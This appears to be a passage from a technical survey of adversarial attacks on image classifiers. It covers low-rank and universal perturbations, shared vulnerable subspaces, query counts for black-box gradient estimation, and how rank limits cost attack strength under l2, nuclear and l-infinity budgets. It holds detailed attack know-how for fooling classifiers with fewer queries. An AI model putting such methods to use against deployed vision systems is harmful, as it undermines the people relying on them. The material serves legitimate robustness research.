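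### Singular values of the perturbation itself

In a more direct test, Liu, Shi and colleagues took C&W perturbations for 1,000 images and kept only the top 20% of the singular values and vectors. The median l2 norm was 2.44 afterwards, compared with 2.27 for the full perturbations. But dropping singular values can only reduce the norm, so a further step must have increased it, presumably by scaling up the truncated perturbations until they fooled the model again.

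If so, the two medians give a rough estimate of how much of a perturbation's squared length the truncation keeps. In the linear model of the row-space argument, a truncated perturbation that keeps a share s of the squared length must be 1/√s times as long as the full one to reach the boundary. A ratio of 2.44 to 2.27 then corresponds to a share of about 87%. For random noise, the top 20% of singular values would hold about 54%. This suggests that C&W perturbations are much more concentrated than noise, though far from having only a few important singular values.

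Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, directly measured the spectrum of PGD perturbations on ten face photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. People could add these perturbations to their own photographs to disrupt face-swapping software, so the attack targets face and image encoders rather than a classifier. The noise column below comes from the quarter-circle law, a standard formula for large random matrices, not from their experiment.

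| Singular values kept, out of 512 | Squared length kept, PGD perturbation | Squared length kept, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 58% | 14% |
| 50 | 83% | 31% |
| 100 | 94% | 53% |

These perturbations can fairly be called approximately low-rank if "low" means a rank of 50 or 100. Storing one as two thin matrices takes about 20% as many numbers as the full perturbation at rank 50, and 39% at rank 100. Truncating to rank 1 discards 93% of the squared length, so a rank-1 attack that works well must use a different perturbation rather than a compressed copy of the one PGD produces.

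The smaller singular values may be partly a by-product of how PGD runs. Cho and colleagues repeated the attack from different random starts and compared the leading singular vectors of two runs. Agreement relative to chance was highest when they compared about 45 vectors. They also shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which destroys its spatial pattern but keeps its values. Beyond the leading singular values, the original spectrum came close to the shuffled one. The part of the perturbation left after removing the first 50 components was mostly fine-grained, with 93% of its squared length in high frequencies. Cho and colleagues caution that this remainder may still help the attack, even though it resembles noise.

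### Directions shared by many images

The row-space argument would be more useful to an attacker if the Jacobians of different images had similar rows. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, tested this on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images, which in the linear model is the δ* of the row-space argument. They scaled these perturbations to length 1, stacked them as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. The singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random directions fall slowly, so many images share directions in which the model is vulnerable.

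They then drew a random perturbation from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, with about 4% of the length of a typical image. It changed the label of nearly 38% of images that they hadn't used to build the subspace. A random perturbation of the same length from the full space changed the label of only 10%. The subspace has less than 0.1% of the full space's dimensions, so this result is much stronger evidence for a useful subspace than the limit of C dimensions.

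A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools a model on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one that changed the label of 85% of images at the same length. They also computed five for another network, GoogLeNet, going through the images in a different order each time. These five were nearly perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1, so there is no single universal direction.

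Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found such perturbations from Jacobians directly. They used the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which describes how the layer's outputs respond to the pixels, and looked for one perturbation ε that disturbs the layer as much as possible over a batch of images:

$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty=L}\ \sum_{j}\lVert J_i(x_j)\,\varepsilon\rVert_q^{q}.$$

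Here J_i(x_j) is the Jacobian of layer i at image x_j, L is the budget, and q controls how much weight the largest disturbances get. The solution is a generalised singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix. This matrix is too large to store, so the method only computes its products with vectors, repeating until the result converges.

Computed from 64 images with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbation changed VGG-19's label for 60% of 50,000 ImageNet images, and for about 63% with a better choice of q. The best rates were 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50, so the often-quoted figure of over 60% applies only to VGG-19. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached only about 20% with 128 images. Small batches could hardly work this well unless the Jacobians shared directions. However, these experiments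 used hidden layers near the input, and the resulting patterns look like edges, so they may reflect early processing common to all images more than anything specific to the classes.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) offers an explanation for the overlap. It found that networks are easiest to fool in the same directions they use to classify. Keeping only the part of each image that lies in those directions gave about the same accuracy as the whole image at the same reduced resolution.

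How much shared directions help on an individual image depends on the captured share, the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in their span. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves a bound that links the average captured share to its spread across images. For example, if 100 directions capture 90% on average, at least 80% of images have a captured share above one half. So if the singular values of the stacked gradients drop quickly, a small subspace is guaranteed to work for most images, whatever the matrix rank of the perturbations in it.

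### The dimension of an adversarial subspace

Some estimates count the perpendicular directions that each fool the model on a single image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected network on MNIST and 15 for a convolutional one. Random perturbations from the span of the 44 directions fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time.

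These counts depend heavily on the perturbation budget. If each direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions, because their squared cosines add up to at most 1. In a linear model, α is the length of the shortest successful perturbation divided by the budget. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples this maximum, and 44 directions correspond to a budget about 6.6 times the shortest successful length. A network with only one weak direction can therefore give a count of 44 on 784 pixels if the budget is large enough for perturbations to succeed at a wide angle to that direction.

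Johnson and Rim tested whether particular directions matter by removing them from adversarial perturbations. Their method computes one direction for each nonlinear layer from the network's weights and the units that are active for the current image, so a small MNIST network has only a handful. Perturbations from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, fooled the network on 28.01% of images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in these directions reduced this to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. This is good evidence that a few directions account for much of a perturbation's effect on a given image, but the directions must be recomputed for each image, and the test covers only MNIST.

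An attack's success within a small subspace is weaker evidence that the subspace captures the model's weak directions than a drop in success when that subspace is removed. Godfrey and colleagues let PGD change only a randomly chosen subset of the pixel values, and found that its success rate dropped markedly only when the subset was smaller than about 10% of the total. An attack can therefore succeed in a subspace unrelated to the model's weak directions.

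In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) changed images of random noise until a ResNet-50 assigned them to a chosen ImageNet class with over 90% confidence, then estimated the dimension of the resulting set. It exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class. This seems to contradict any claim that adversarial perturbations are low-dimensional.

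But this is the dimension of the images, not of the perturbations. Random noise already varies in every dimension, so if a small perturbation is enough to reach any class, the perturbed images will still vary in nearly all of them, even though the perturbations could all lie in a small subspace. An attacker who starts from a photograph needs only a direction that leads out of its current class. The shared directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found can provide one even if the images on the other side of the boundary fill almost the whole space.

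## Why a smaller search space can need fewer queries

An attacker who sees only a model's scores has to estimate the gradient from queries, each of which gives the slope in a single direction. Searching fewer directions helps only if they contain enough of the gradient. The captured share measures how much they contain, and the number of queries can be calculated from it.

### How much of the gradient a few probes recover

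Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient g over all d values. The attacker picks q random directions u₁, ..., u_q, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. Measuring the slopes g·u_i takes q + 1 queries. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that the best estimate from these slopes is the projection of the gradient onto the span of the probes:

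$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{q}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

"Best" means that it has the largest squared cosine with the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match in direction and 0 is a right angle. The expected squared cosine follows from a symmetry argument:

1. The squared cosine of ĝ with g is the sum of the q terms (g·u_i)²/‖g‖².
2. With q = d probes, the estimate is exact and the terms add up to 1.
3. The directions are random, so every term has the same average, which must be 1/d.
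4. With q probes, the average is therefore q/d.

Now let the attacker draw the probes from a subspace with m dimensions that captures a share s of the gradient's squared length. The slopes depend only on the part of g inside the subspace. By the same argument, q probes recover q/m of that part's squared length, and the part holds a share s of the whole:

$$\mathbb E[\cos^2]=\frac{q}{d}\ \text{ in the full space},\qquad \mathbb E[\cos^2]=\frac{s\,q}{m}\ \text{ in the subspace, for } q\le m.$$

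At q = m, the attacker knows everything about the part in the subspace, so the squared cosine can't rise above s. Below that ceiling, the subspace improves the squared cosine by a factor of

$$\text{gain}=\frac{s\,d}{m}.$$

For example, an attacker who enlarges perturbations of 56 by 56 pixels to full size searches m = 9,408 dimensions out of d = 150,528. If those dimensions capture 40% of the gradient, the gain is 0.4 × d/m = 0.4 × 16 = 6.4.

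| Probes | Squared cosine, full space | Squared cosine, subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0033 | 0.021 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| 9,408 | 0.0625 | 0.40 |
| 60,211 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.40 |

The full space catches up only after about 60,000 probes, far more than most attacks use.

An attack can succeed with an inaccurate gradient estimate, even one whose squared cosine with the true gradient is only 0.021. Let the l2 budget be κ times the length of the shortest successful perturbation. In the linear model, a perturbation that uses the whole budget succeeds if its cosine with the gradient is at least 1/κ. The attacker therefore needs about d/κ² probes in the full space and m/(sκ²) in the subspace. With κ = 10, these are 1,505 and 235 probes, so the query count falls by the same factor as the gain, 6.4. The subspace attack can succeed only if s is at least 1/κ², so the saving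 depends on how large a perturbation the budget allows.

Real attacks estimate the gradient again after each step. Cheng, Wu and Zhu consider losses whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. For these losses, a step of the right size along the estimate improves the loss by at least C‖∇f‖²/(2L), where C is the squared cosine. Doubling q, the number of probes per round, doubles this guaranteed progress, so their bound on the total number of queries doesn't depend on q. A subspace lowers the total by the same factor sd/m if it still captures a share s of the gradient in later rounds.

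### Why a random subspace doesn't help

The common argument for a smaller search space leaves out s. Tu and colleagues argue that a smaller dimension d should save queries because the error of gradient-free methods shrinks like √(d/T) after T rounds. But in a smaller space, this rate describes progress towards the best point in that space, which may be a poor one. Cheng, Wu and Zhu also point out in a footnote that restricting the search can make the true optimum unreachable.

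Tu and colleagues concede that estimation errors in different reduced dimensions can't be compared directly. Even if they could, the error bound wouldn't show whether a smaller dimension gives a better estimate. At the scaling they recommend, the bound is about four times the gradient's squared length in any large dimension, while simply estimating the gradient as zero gives an error equal to the squared length. In *Spanning attack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state the missing condition that the subspace must still capture most small adversarial perturbations.

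A random subspace with m dimensions captures a share of m/d on average, so its average gain is exactly 1. In high dimensions, the share varies little from one random subspace to another. For m = 9,408, the average share is 6.25% and the standard deviation is below 0.1 percentage points.

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, ran a score-based attack in random subspaces on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Beyond about 500 of the 3,072 dimensions, enlarging the subspace barely changed the failure rate or the query counts. At 2,000 dimensions, the failure rate was about 10%, similar to that of the full space. They took this plateau as evidence that the problem has a lower dimension than it seems. However, the experiment isn't evidence of low dimension, because the linear model predicts the same plateau for a gradient with no special structure. In that model,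 a random subspace makes no difference until its ceiling of m/d becomes too low for the attack. In their second, more informative experiment, subspaces spanned by other models' gradients captured more of the attacked model's gradient than random subspaces did, and attacks in them failed less often.

The same trade-off holds when the model returns only labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, bound the expected cosine by

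$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{q/m},$$

where ρ² is the captured share and c lies between 2/π and 1. They report ρ = 0.5 for a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions. The captured share is then 25%, and the gain is 4 in queries, or 2 in the cosine. For 100 probes, they put the cosine at about 0.02 in the full space and 0.06 in the subspace. The second figure is too high, since their formula allows at most 0.052 even with c = 1, and doubling 0.02 gives 0.04.

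Ma and colleagues calculate how much accuracy an attacker loses by learning only the sign of each slope. The expected squared cosine becomes

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\Big),$$

or about 64% of the value for scores. With 500 probes in the full space, this is 0.0021 instead of 0.0033. Since the loss of accuracy is the same in a subspace, the gain is still sd/m, but one complete set of perpendicular probes now reaches only about 0.64s.

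### Searching over factors

The directions open to a factorised attack change with its factors. Take a rank-1 perturbation uvᵀ of one colour channel with M rows and N columns. Changing u by ha and v by hb, where h is a small step size, gives

$$(u+ha)(v+hb)^{\top}=uv^{\top}+h\,(av^{\top}+ub^{\top})+h^2ab^{\top}.$$

For small h, the last term is negligible, and the query measures a slope in the direction avᵀ + ubᵀ. At any one step, these directions form a subspace of M + N − 1 dimensions, the tangent space at uvᵀ, so the gain formula applies.

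Write the gradient as an M by N matrix G, and scale u and v to length 1. The squared length of the part of G in the tangent space is

$$\lVert G^{\top}u\rVert^2+\lVert Gv\rVert^2-(u^{\top}Gv)^2.$$

The first two terms count the parts that the attacker can reach by changing the row pattern and the column pattern, and the third removes their overlap. For random u and v, the terms average 1/M, 1/N and 1/(MN) of ‖G‖², so the captured share averages

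$$\frac1M+\frac1N-\frac1{MN}=\frac{M+N-1}{MN}.$$

This equals the tangent space's share of the dimensions, so the gain is 1. For a 224 by 224 channel, both shares are 447/50,176, or 0.89%. The result holds for every G, so a randomly initialised factorised attack starts with no advantage even when the gradient has rank 1. The same is true at rank r, where both shares are r(M + N − r)/(MN).

Other starting points don't avoid this. If both factors start at zero, the tangent space is empty and the attacker measures no slope. LoRA, a method that fine-tunes language models with two thin matrices, usually starts with one matrix random and the other zero, as Liu, Shi and colleagues describe. For a rank-1 perturbation with random v and u = 0, only the directions avᵀ are available, where a is any vector. These make up 1/N of the dimensions and contain on average 1/N of the gradient, so the gain is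 again 1.

Any advantage has to come from moving the factors towards the gradient's leading singular vectors, or from starting near them. The linear model shows how quickly this can happen in one 224 by 224 channel:

1. Pick a random row pattern v and probe each image row with it. This takes 224 queries and gives Gv, which becomes the new u after scaling. The squared cosine of uvᵀ with G averages 1/224, as it would after 224 random probes in the full space.
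2. Keep u and probe each image column with it. Another 224 queries give Gᵀu, which becomes the new v. The squared cosine is now roughly the sum of e_i², where e_i is the share of G's squared length in its i-th singular value.
3. Repeat. This is power iteration, a standard way of finding leading singular vectors.

The first two steps use 448 queries, and the same number of random probes in the full space would have reached 0.89%. If G looks like noise, the sum of e_i² is also about 0.89%, so there is still no gain. If G has rank 1, the sum is 1, and the attacker has recovered the channel's whole gradient with 448 queries. Low matrix rank can therefore save many queries, but only from the second step on.

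Real gradients lie between these extremes. Cho and colleagues measured a spectrum for 512 by 512 face-photograph perturbations, which gives an idea of the range. If a gradient had the same spectrum, the sum of e_i² would be at least 0.02, so the first two steps would have a gain of about 5. Factors that already matched the gradient's r leading singular vectors would perform as follows.

| Rank r | Share of the dimensions | Captured share, matched factors | Gain |
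|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 6.9% | 18 |
| 20 | 7.7% | 58% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 18.6% | 83% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 35.2% | 94% | 2.7 |

Lowering the rank increases the gain but limits how much the attack can achieve. The gains are calculated for ideal factors, which the attacker doesn't have at the start. The spectrum of a PGD perturbation may also differ from that of the gradients used to compute it.

A good initial guess avoids part of the search. Cheng, Wu and Zhu calculate what happens when the attacker adds one promising direction, such as a surrogate model's gradient, to q random probes. If its squared cosine with the true gradient is D, the expected squared cosine of the estimate becomes

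$$D+\frac{q}{d-1}(1-D).$$

A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 has D = 0.01, which makes it about as useful as 1,500 random probes on a 224 by 224 colour image. A factorised attack could use this gradient too, by starting from its leading singular vectors.

### Difficulties in optimising the factors

The factors are harder to optimise than the perturbation. Even if the loss is linear in the perturbation, it isn't convex in u and v together. The pairs (u, v) and (−u, −v) give the same perturbation, but the pair halfway between them is (0, 0), which gives no perturbation. Every matching pair of the gradient's singular vectors is also a fixed point of the alternating steps above, although only the leading pair is stable. An attack that starts near a weaker pair can therefore progress slowly for many queries.

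The scales of the factors can drift as well. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the perturbation unchanged, but an ordinary gradient step on u now moves the image 100 times less, and a step on v moves it 100 times more. The attack then barely improves u or overshoots on v. Rescaling both factors to equal length after every step prevents this and requires no extra queries. At higher ranks, the columns of U can also become nearly parallel, so the attacker should keep them perpendicular to avoid using several queries to probe almost the same direction.

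The term h²abᵀ is a further problem for black-box attackers because it is small only if h is small compared with u and v, which are small at the start of an attack. Changing one factor at a time removes the term. Measuring the loss at both +h and −h also cancels it in the linear model, but this takes two queries per slope.

The attacker also doesn't know the best rank in advance. It depends on the budget and on the gradient's spectrum, which a black-box attacker can't observe. In the table's example, a rank-1 perturbation can have a squared cosine of at most 0.069 with the gradient, so it succeeds only if κ is at least 3.8. A tighter budget calls for a higher rank, which has a smaller gain. The attacker could start at rank 1 and add factors when progress stops, but the queries used before each increase also count toward the total.

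### What optimisation theory says about dimension

Attacks that use only model outputs are a form of zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), Duchi, Jordan and colleagues analysed methods that evaluate a noisy convex function at two points per round. After k rounds in d dimensions, the error is proportional to √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for methods that receive gradients, so reaching the same error takes d times as many rounds. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

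Their lower bound relies on noise, and it was long unclear whether exact function values would avoid the factor d. A single real number can encode any amount of information, so counting the returned numbers doesn't establish a lower bound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, settled this up to logarithmic factors for convex functions with bounded slope. Any method that uses only function values needs on the order of d·min(d, 1/η²) evaluations to get within η of the minimum, whereas gradient methods need about 1/η².

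For smooth non-convex functions, an attacker cannot, in the worst case, learn the useful directions once and then reuse them. Xia and Yuan (2026) show this in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*. They construct functions with about 1/η² stages, each with a new hidden direction, and prove that finding a point where the gradient's length is at most η takes on the order of d/η² exact evaluations. A classifier may well be easier, because its gradient often changes little from one step to the next. Cheng, Wu and Zhu therefore use the previous gradient estimate as the promising direction for the next round.

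Other results replace d with an effective dimension. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the largest value, over all points, of the sum of powers of the singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the i-th singular value is at most C/i², the sum of the singular values is at most 2C in any dimension. The paper's bound for general non-convex functions still contains a term proportional to d, though with a better dependence on accuracy.

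*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, October 2026) gives the sharpest bounds of this kind. It considers functions whose total upward curvature is at most E times the largest curvature allowed in any one direction. Let T be, up to a constant, the number of steps gradient descent needs. If ET is at most d, randomised methods need on the order of ET evaluations instead of dT. With d = 150,528, T = 100 and E = 10, that is about 1,000 instead of 15 million, ignoring constant factors. Deterministic methods lose most of this saving. They need on the order of d·min(T, √(ET)) evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor, or about 4.8 million in this example.

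Factorisation is still useful despite these bounds, even though the randomised method searches all d dimensions and doesn't need to know where the curvature is, because the bounds don't limit how far the method moves. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, one random probe is enough to find a direction that lowers the correct class's margin, and the attacker can follow it until the label changes. The resulting perturbation is typically about √d times as long as the shortest successful one, or 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. A limit on perturbation size rules this out and returns the query count to d/κ², so low curvature can't replace a high captured share.

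Sparsity is a closer parallel to low-rank gradients. *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions* (2017) gives bounds that grow only logarithmically with d if the function or its derivatives are sparse, meaning that few coordinates matter. The method doesn't need to be given these coordinates in advance. It finds them during the search, as a factorised attack has to find its row and column patterns.

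### Which assumptions hold for classifiers

The pixel-subset experiments of Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the linear model is a fair approximation for small perturbations. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* notes that a network is smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a limited rate, if it has bounded weights and smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU. ReLU networks are not smooth in this sense because their units switch on and off, so the paper proves its results for them under a weaker condition, that the gradient is nearly constant around each image. It reports that trained feed-forward ReLU networks meet this condition in experiments.

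Convexity is much harder to defend, since the loss of a deep classifier is generally not convex in the pixels. This affects the convergence guarantee of Cheng, Wu and Zhu, but not the formulas for the squared cosine, which need only the local slopes. The assumption of exact values can also fail. If a service rounds its scores, a very small probe may leave the returned score unchanged, and a larger probe gives a less accurate slope where the loss is curved.

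Effective dimension is hard to check. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) points out that computing the effective rank of a large language model's loss takes too much computation to be practical, so nobody can easily confirm that the rank is independent of model size. That problem concerns the model's parameters, but an attacker who sees only outputs can't compute second derivatives with respect to the pixels either.

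The lower bounds hold for the hardest function in each class, and none of these results shows that image classifiers are that hard. Yue and colleagues mention that a few hundred steps of a standard zeroth-order method are enough to find an adversarial image. An attack can stop as soon as the label changes, long before it reaches a minimum or a point where the gradient vanishes. If the perturbation budget is 30 times the length of the shortest successful perturbation, the linear model predicts about 170 probes even in the full search space.

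## How much attack strength a rank limit gives up

A rank limit shrinks the search by ruling out most perturbations, usually including the strongest one. Under a linear loss, the cost of this can be calculated exactly. Let G be the gradient for one colour channel, written as an n by n matrix. A perturbation δ raises the loss by

$$\langle G,\delta\rangle=\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,\delta_{ij},$$

and the attacker wants the largest gain that the size budget allows. The best perturbation, and the cost of limiting its rank, depend on the norm that measures size.

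### Under an l2 budget

Without a rank limit, the best perturbation is a multiple of G. With a limit of r, the attacker should keep the r largest singular values of G, together with their vectors, and scale the result up to the budget ε. Its gain is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\varepsilon\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}.$$

The ratio of the two is √s, where s is the captured share, so a rank-limited perturbation must be 1/√s times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect. The table gives this factor for a 224 by 224 channel and three invented spectra.

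| i-th singular value of G | Captured share, rank 22 | Size factor, rank 22 | Size factor, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 97.6% | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 1/√i | 61.6% | 1.27 | 2.4 |
| All equal | 9.8% | 3.2 | 15 |

A limit of about a tenth of full rank gives up almost no attack strength if the singular values fall quickly. Real gradients probably lie between the first two rows. Cho and colleagues measured perturbations of face photographs in which rank 50 out of 512 kept 83% of the squared length, which gives a factor of 1.10. Even pure noise does better than the last row, because its singular values are not all equal. Its top 50 singular values hold 31% of the squared length, which gives a factor of 1.8.

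### Under a nuclear-norm budget

A nuclear-norm budget ρ limits the sum of the singular values of δ. Each unit of that sum raises the loss most when the attacker puts it on the leading pair of singular vectors of G, so the perturbation ρu₁v₁ᵀ is optimal, with a gain of ρσ₁. This perturbation has rank 1 for any gradient, so a rank limit does not weaken the attack.

A nuclear-norm budget inherently favours low-rank perturbations. A perturbation proportional to the full gradient gains only ρ(Σσᵢ²)/(Σσᵢ). The rank-1 perturbation gains 3.7 times as much if the singular values fall as 1/i, 4.8 times as much if they fall as 1/√i, and the same if they are all equal. An advantage for LoRa-PGD over PGD at equal nuclear norm is therefore expected, and is little evidence of how well the factorisation works.

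Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021) used this optimum to build an attack in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*. In each round, the attack finds the best rank-1 perturbation for the current gradient and moves the image part of the way towards it. This requires only the leading pair of singular vectors, whereas PGD would need a full SVD to project onto the nuclear-norm budget. They tested the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which classified 81.25% of unperturbed images correctly.

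| Attack, 20 rounds | Accuracy under attack | Mean l2 norm | Mean nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity budget 8/255 | 49.95% | 1.68 | 3.88 |
| Frank-Wolfe, nuclear-norm budget 1 | 44.28% | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Frank-Wolfe, nuclear-norm budget 3 | 3.06% | 3.37 | 2.72 |

With a budget of 3, the Frank-Wolfe attack reduces the model's accuracy to nearly zero. Its perturbations are 30% smaller than PGD's in nuclear norm but twice as large in l2 norm. With a budget of 1, the attack beats PGD with smaller perturbations in both norms. But this PGD attack works under an l-infinity budget and changes nearly every pixel by a similar amount, including pixels that hardly affect the loss, which increases the perturbation's l2 norm. An l2 version of PGD would be a fairer baseline.

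### Under an l-infinity budget

An l-infinity budget favours high rank. Each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best perturbation is ε·sign(G), which usually has full rank. Its gain is ε times the sum of all |G_ij|.

The best rank-1 perturbation under this budget has the form εuvᵀ, where every entry of u and v is +1 or −1. If G is unstructured noise, its gain has a simple upper bound:

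1. The vectors u and v each have length √n, so uᵀGv is at most nσ₁.
2. For independent normal entries with variance 1, σ₁ is about 2√n, which makes the bound 2n√n.
3. The absolute values of the entries average 0.80, so the unrestricted attack gains 0.80n².
4. The rank-1 attack therefore reaches at most about 2.5/√n of the best gain, or 17% for n = 224.

The attacker can always get 1/√n, or 6.7%, of the full-rank attack's strength by picking a random u and then giving each column the sign that raises the loss. So on a noise-like gradient, a rank-1 attack needs about 6 to 15 times the l-infinity budget to match a full-rank one.

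A rank limit gives up much less attack strength when the gradient is smooth. For the ramp G_ij = i − j + ½, whose signs have rank 224, a rank-1 perturbation that darkens the top half of the image and brightens the bottom half still reaches about 75% of the best gain. The attacker can recover the rest by multiplying the factors first and clipping afterwards. The ramp has rank 2, so two thin matrices with 896 numbers in total can produce a large multiple of it. Clipping each value to between −ε and +ε then turns this product into the full-rank sign pattern, so a rank limit on the factors no longer limits the rank of the perturbation.

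### What the valid pixel range changes

Clipping to the valid brightness range also breaks the factor structure, but here it usually weakens the attack. Suppose the gradient is the same positive number at every pixel, and a random 20% of the pixels are already white. An unrestricted attacker puts the whole l2 budget into the other pixels. A rank-1 attacker can't skip scattered pixels, because each entry of a factor affects a whole row or column. If the rank-1 attacker brightens every pixel equally, clipping removes a fifth of the perturbation's squared length, and the attack needs 1.12 times the budget to match the unrestricted attack's gain.

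LoRa-PGD loses attack strength because Savostianova and colleagues scale the product of the factors to the budget before they clip it, so the change that reaches the model can be smaller than the budget allows. PGD starts each round from the clipped image and can use the remaining budget to change other pixels.

*Mind the box* (2021) studies a similar conflict for the l1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Under a linear loss, the best l1 perturbation puts the whole budget on the single value with the steepest slope. But brightnesses lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker has to change at least 12 values to use the paper's full budget of 12. The pixel range matters less for the usual l2 and l-infinity budgets because they are much smaller. A nuclear-norm optimum can also exceed the pixel range if its leading singular vectors are concentrated on a few rows and columns. The best perturbation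 under both the norm limit and the pixel range has no simple formula, so Kazemi and colleagues ignore the pixel range until the last round and accept losing their attack's convergence guarantee.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the shortest successful perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace with the shortest in the full d-dimensional space. For a linear classifier, it proves that the first is about √(d/m) times as long, because a random subspace captures on average m/d of the gradient's squared length. With m = 0.01d, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as long, which can still be too small to see.

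The theorem's bounds become tight for large subspaces. For d = 150,528, m = 9,408 and 1,000 classes, the predicted factor is 4, and under the theorem the true factor lies between 3.86 and 4.15 with a probability of about 98%.

For other classifiers, the result requires a nearly flat decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness at each boundary point by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and they use the smallest such radius. At m = 0.01d, this radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The condition tightens as the subspace shrinks, because the perturbation must be longer and the boundary can curve more over a longer distance.

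They then measured the factor for LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, using 1,000 random images per network and a new subspace for each image. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average factor was 1.00 to 1.10 times √(d/m). At one hundredth, perturbations for VGG-19 had to be 10.4 times as long, compared with a predicted 10 times.

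How a rank limit compares with a random subspace of the same dimension depends on the gradient. Rank-50 matrices in a 512 by 512 channel have 18.6% as many dimensions as the full space, and a random subspace of that size would need perturbations 2.3 times as long as unrestricted ones. The best rank-50 perturbation needs to be 1.8 times as long when the gradient is noise and 1.10 times as long when it has the measured face spectrum, because the attacker can fit the factors to the gradient. If all the gradient's singular values are equal, though, the perturbation must be 3.2 times as long, which is longer than the random subspace requires.

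### How the cost depends on the norm

Fawzi and colleagues considered only the l2 norm and the length of the shortest perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues measured success rates and found a law that covers other norms too. When PGD may change only a random share s of the pixel values, its success rate depends on the budget and the share through a single number,

$$\varepsilon\,s^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

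where p identifies the norm of the budget. For l2, q is 2, which gives the same factor of 1/√s as before. For l-infinity, q is 1 and the attacker needs 1/s times the budget. Restricting an attack to 1% of the values therefore costs a factor of 10 under l2 and 100 under l-infinity.

The law follows from a linear classifier with slopes w. The size of the smallest successful perturbation is the amount the score has to fall divided by the q-norm of the slopes the attacker can use, (Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q). A random share s of the values contains on average a share s of the sum, so the q-norm shrinks by a factor of about s^(1/q). Besides the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Godfrey and colleagues tested the law with a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, drawing a different subset for each image. The rescaled success curves nearly coincided under l2 and l-infinity budgets, but the law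 held only partly under an l1 budget.

The law also explains why success fell markedly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values. With an l-infinity budget, changing 10% of the values is equivalent to changing all of them with a tenth of the budget. If a tenth of the budget is enough for most images, the restriction barely lowers the success rate. The 10% threshold therefore depends on the models and budgets in the experiment, and a tighter budget would raise it.

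Pixel subsets are a poor guide to how much strength a low-rank attack loses under an l-infinity budget. A rank-1 perturbation has as many degrees of freedom as 447 of the 50,176 pixels in a channel. On the same noise-like gradient, an attacker limited to 447 random pixels would need 112 times the budget to match an unrestricted attack, while a rank-1 attacker would need 6 to 15 times. The rank-1 attacker needs less because a low-rank perturbation can change every pixel, and an l-infinity budget limits the size of each change but not the number of pixels changed.

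### When a small subspace contains adversarial perturbations

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* turns the captured share into a guarantee about the success rate. It calls a subspace adversarially viable if the captured share is at least α² on all but a fraction δ of the images. Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, the share of images that an attacker can push across the boundary is

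$$\text{fooling rate}\ \ge\ P(\text{margin}\le\alpha\varepsilon)-\delta,$$

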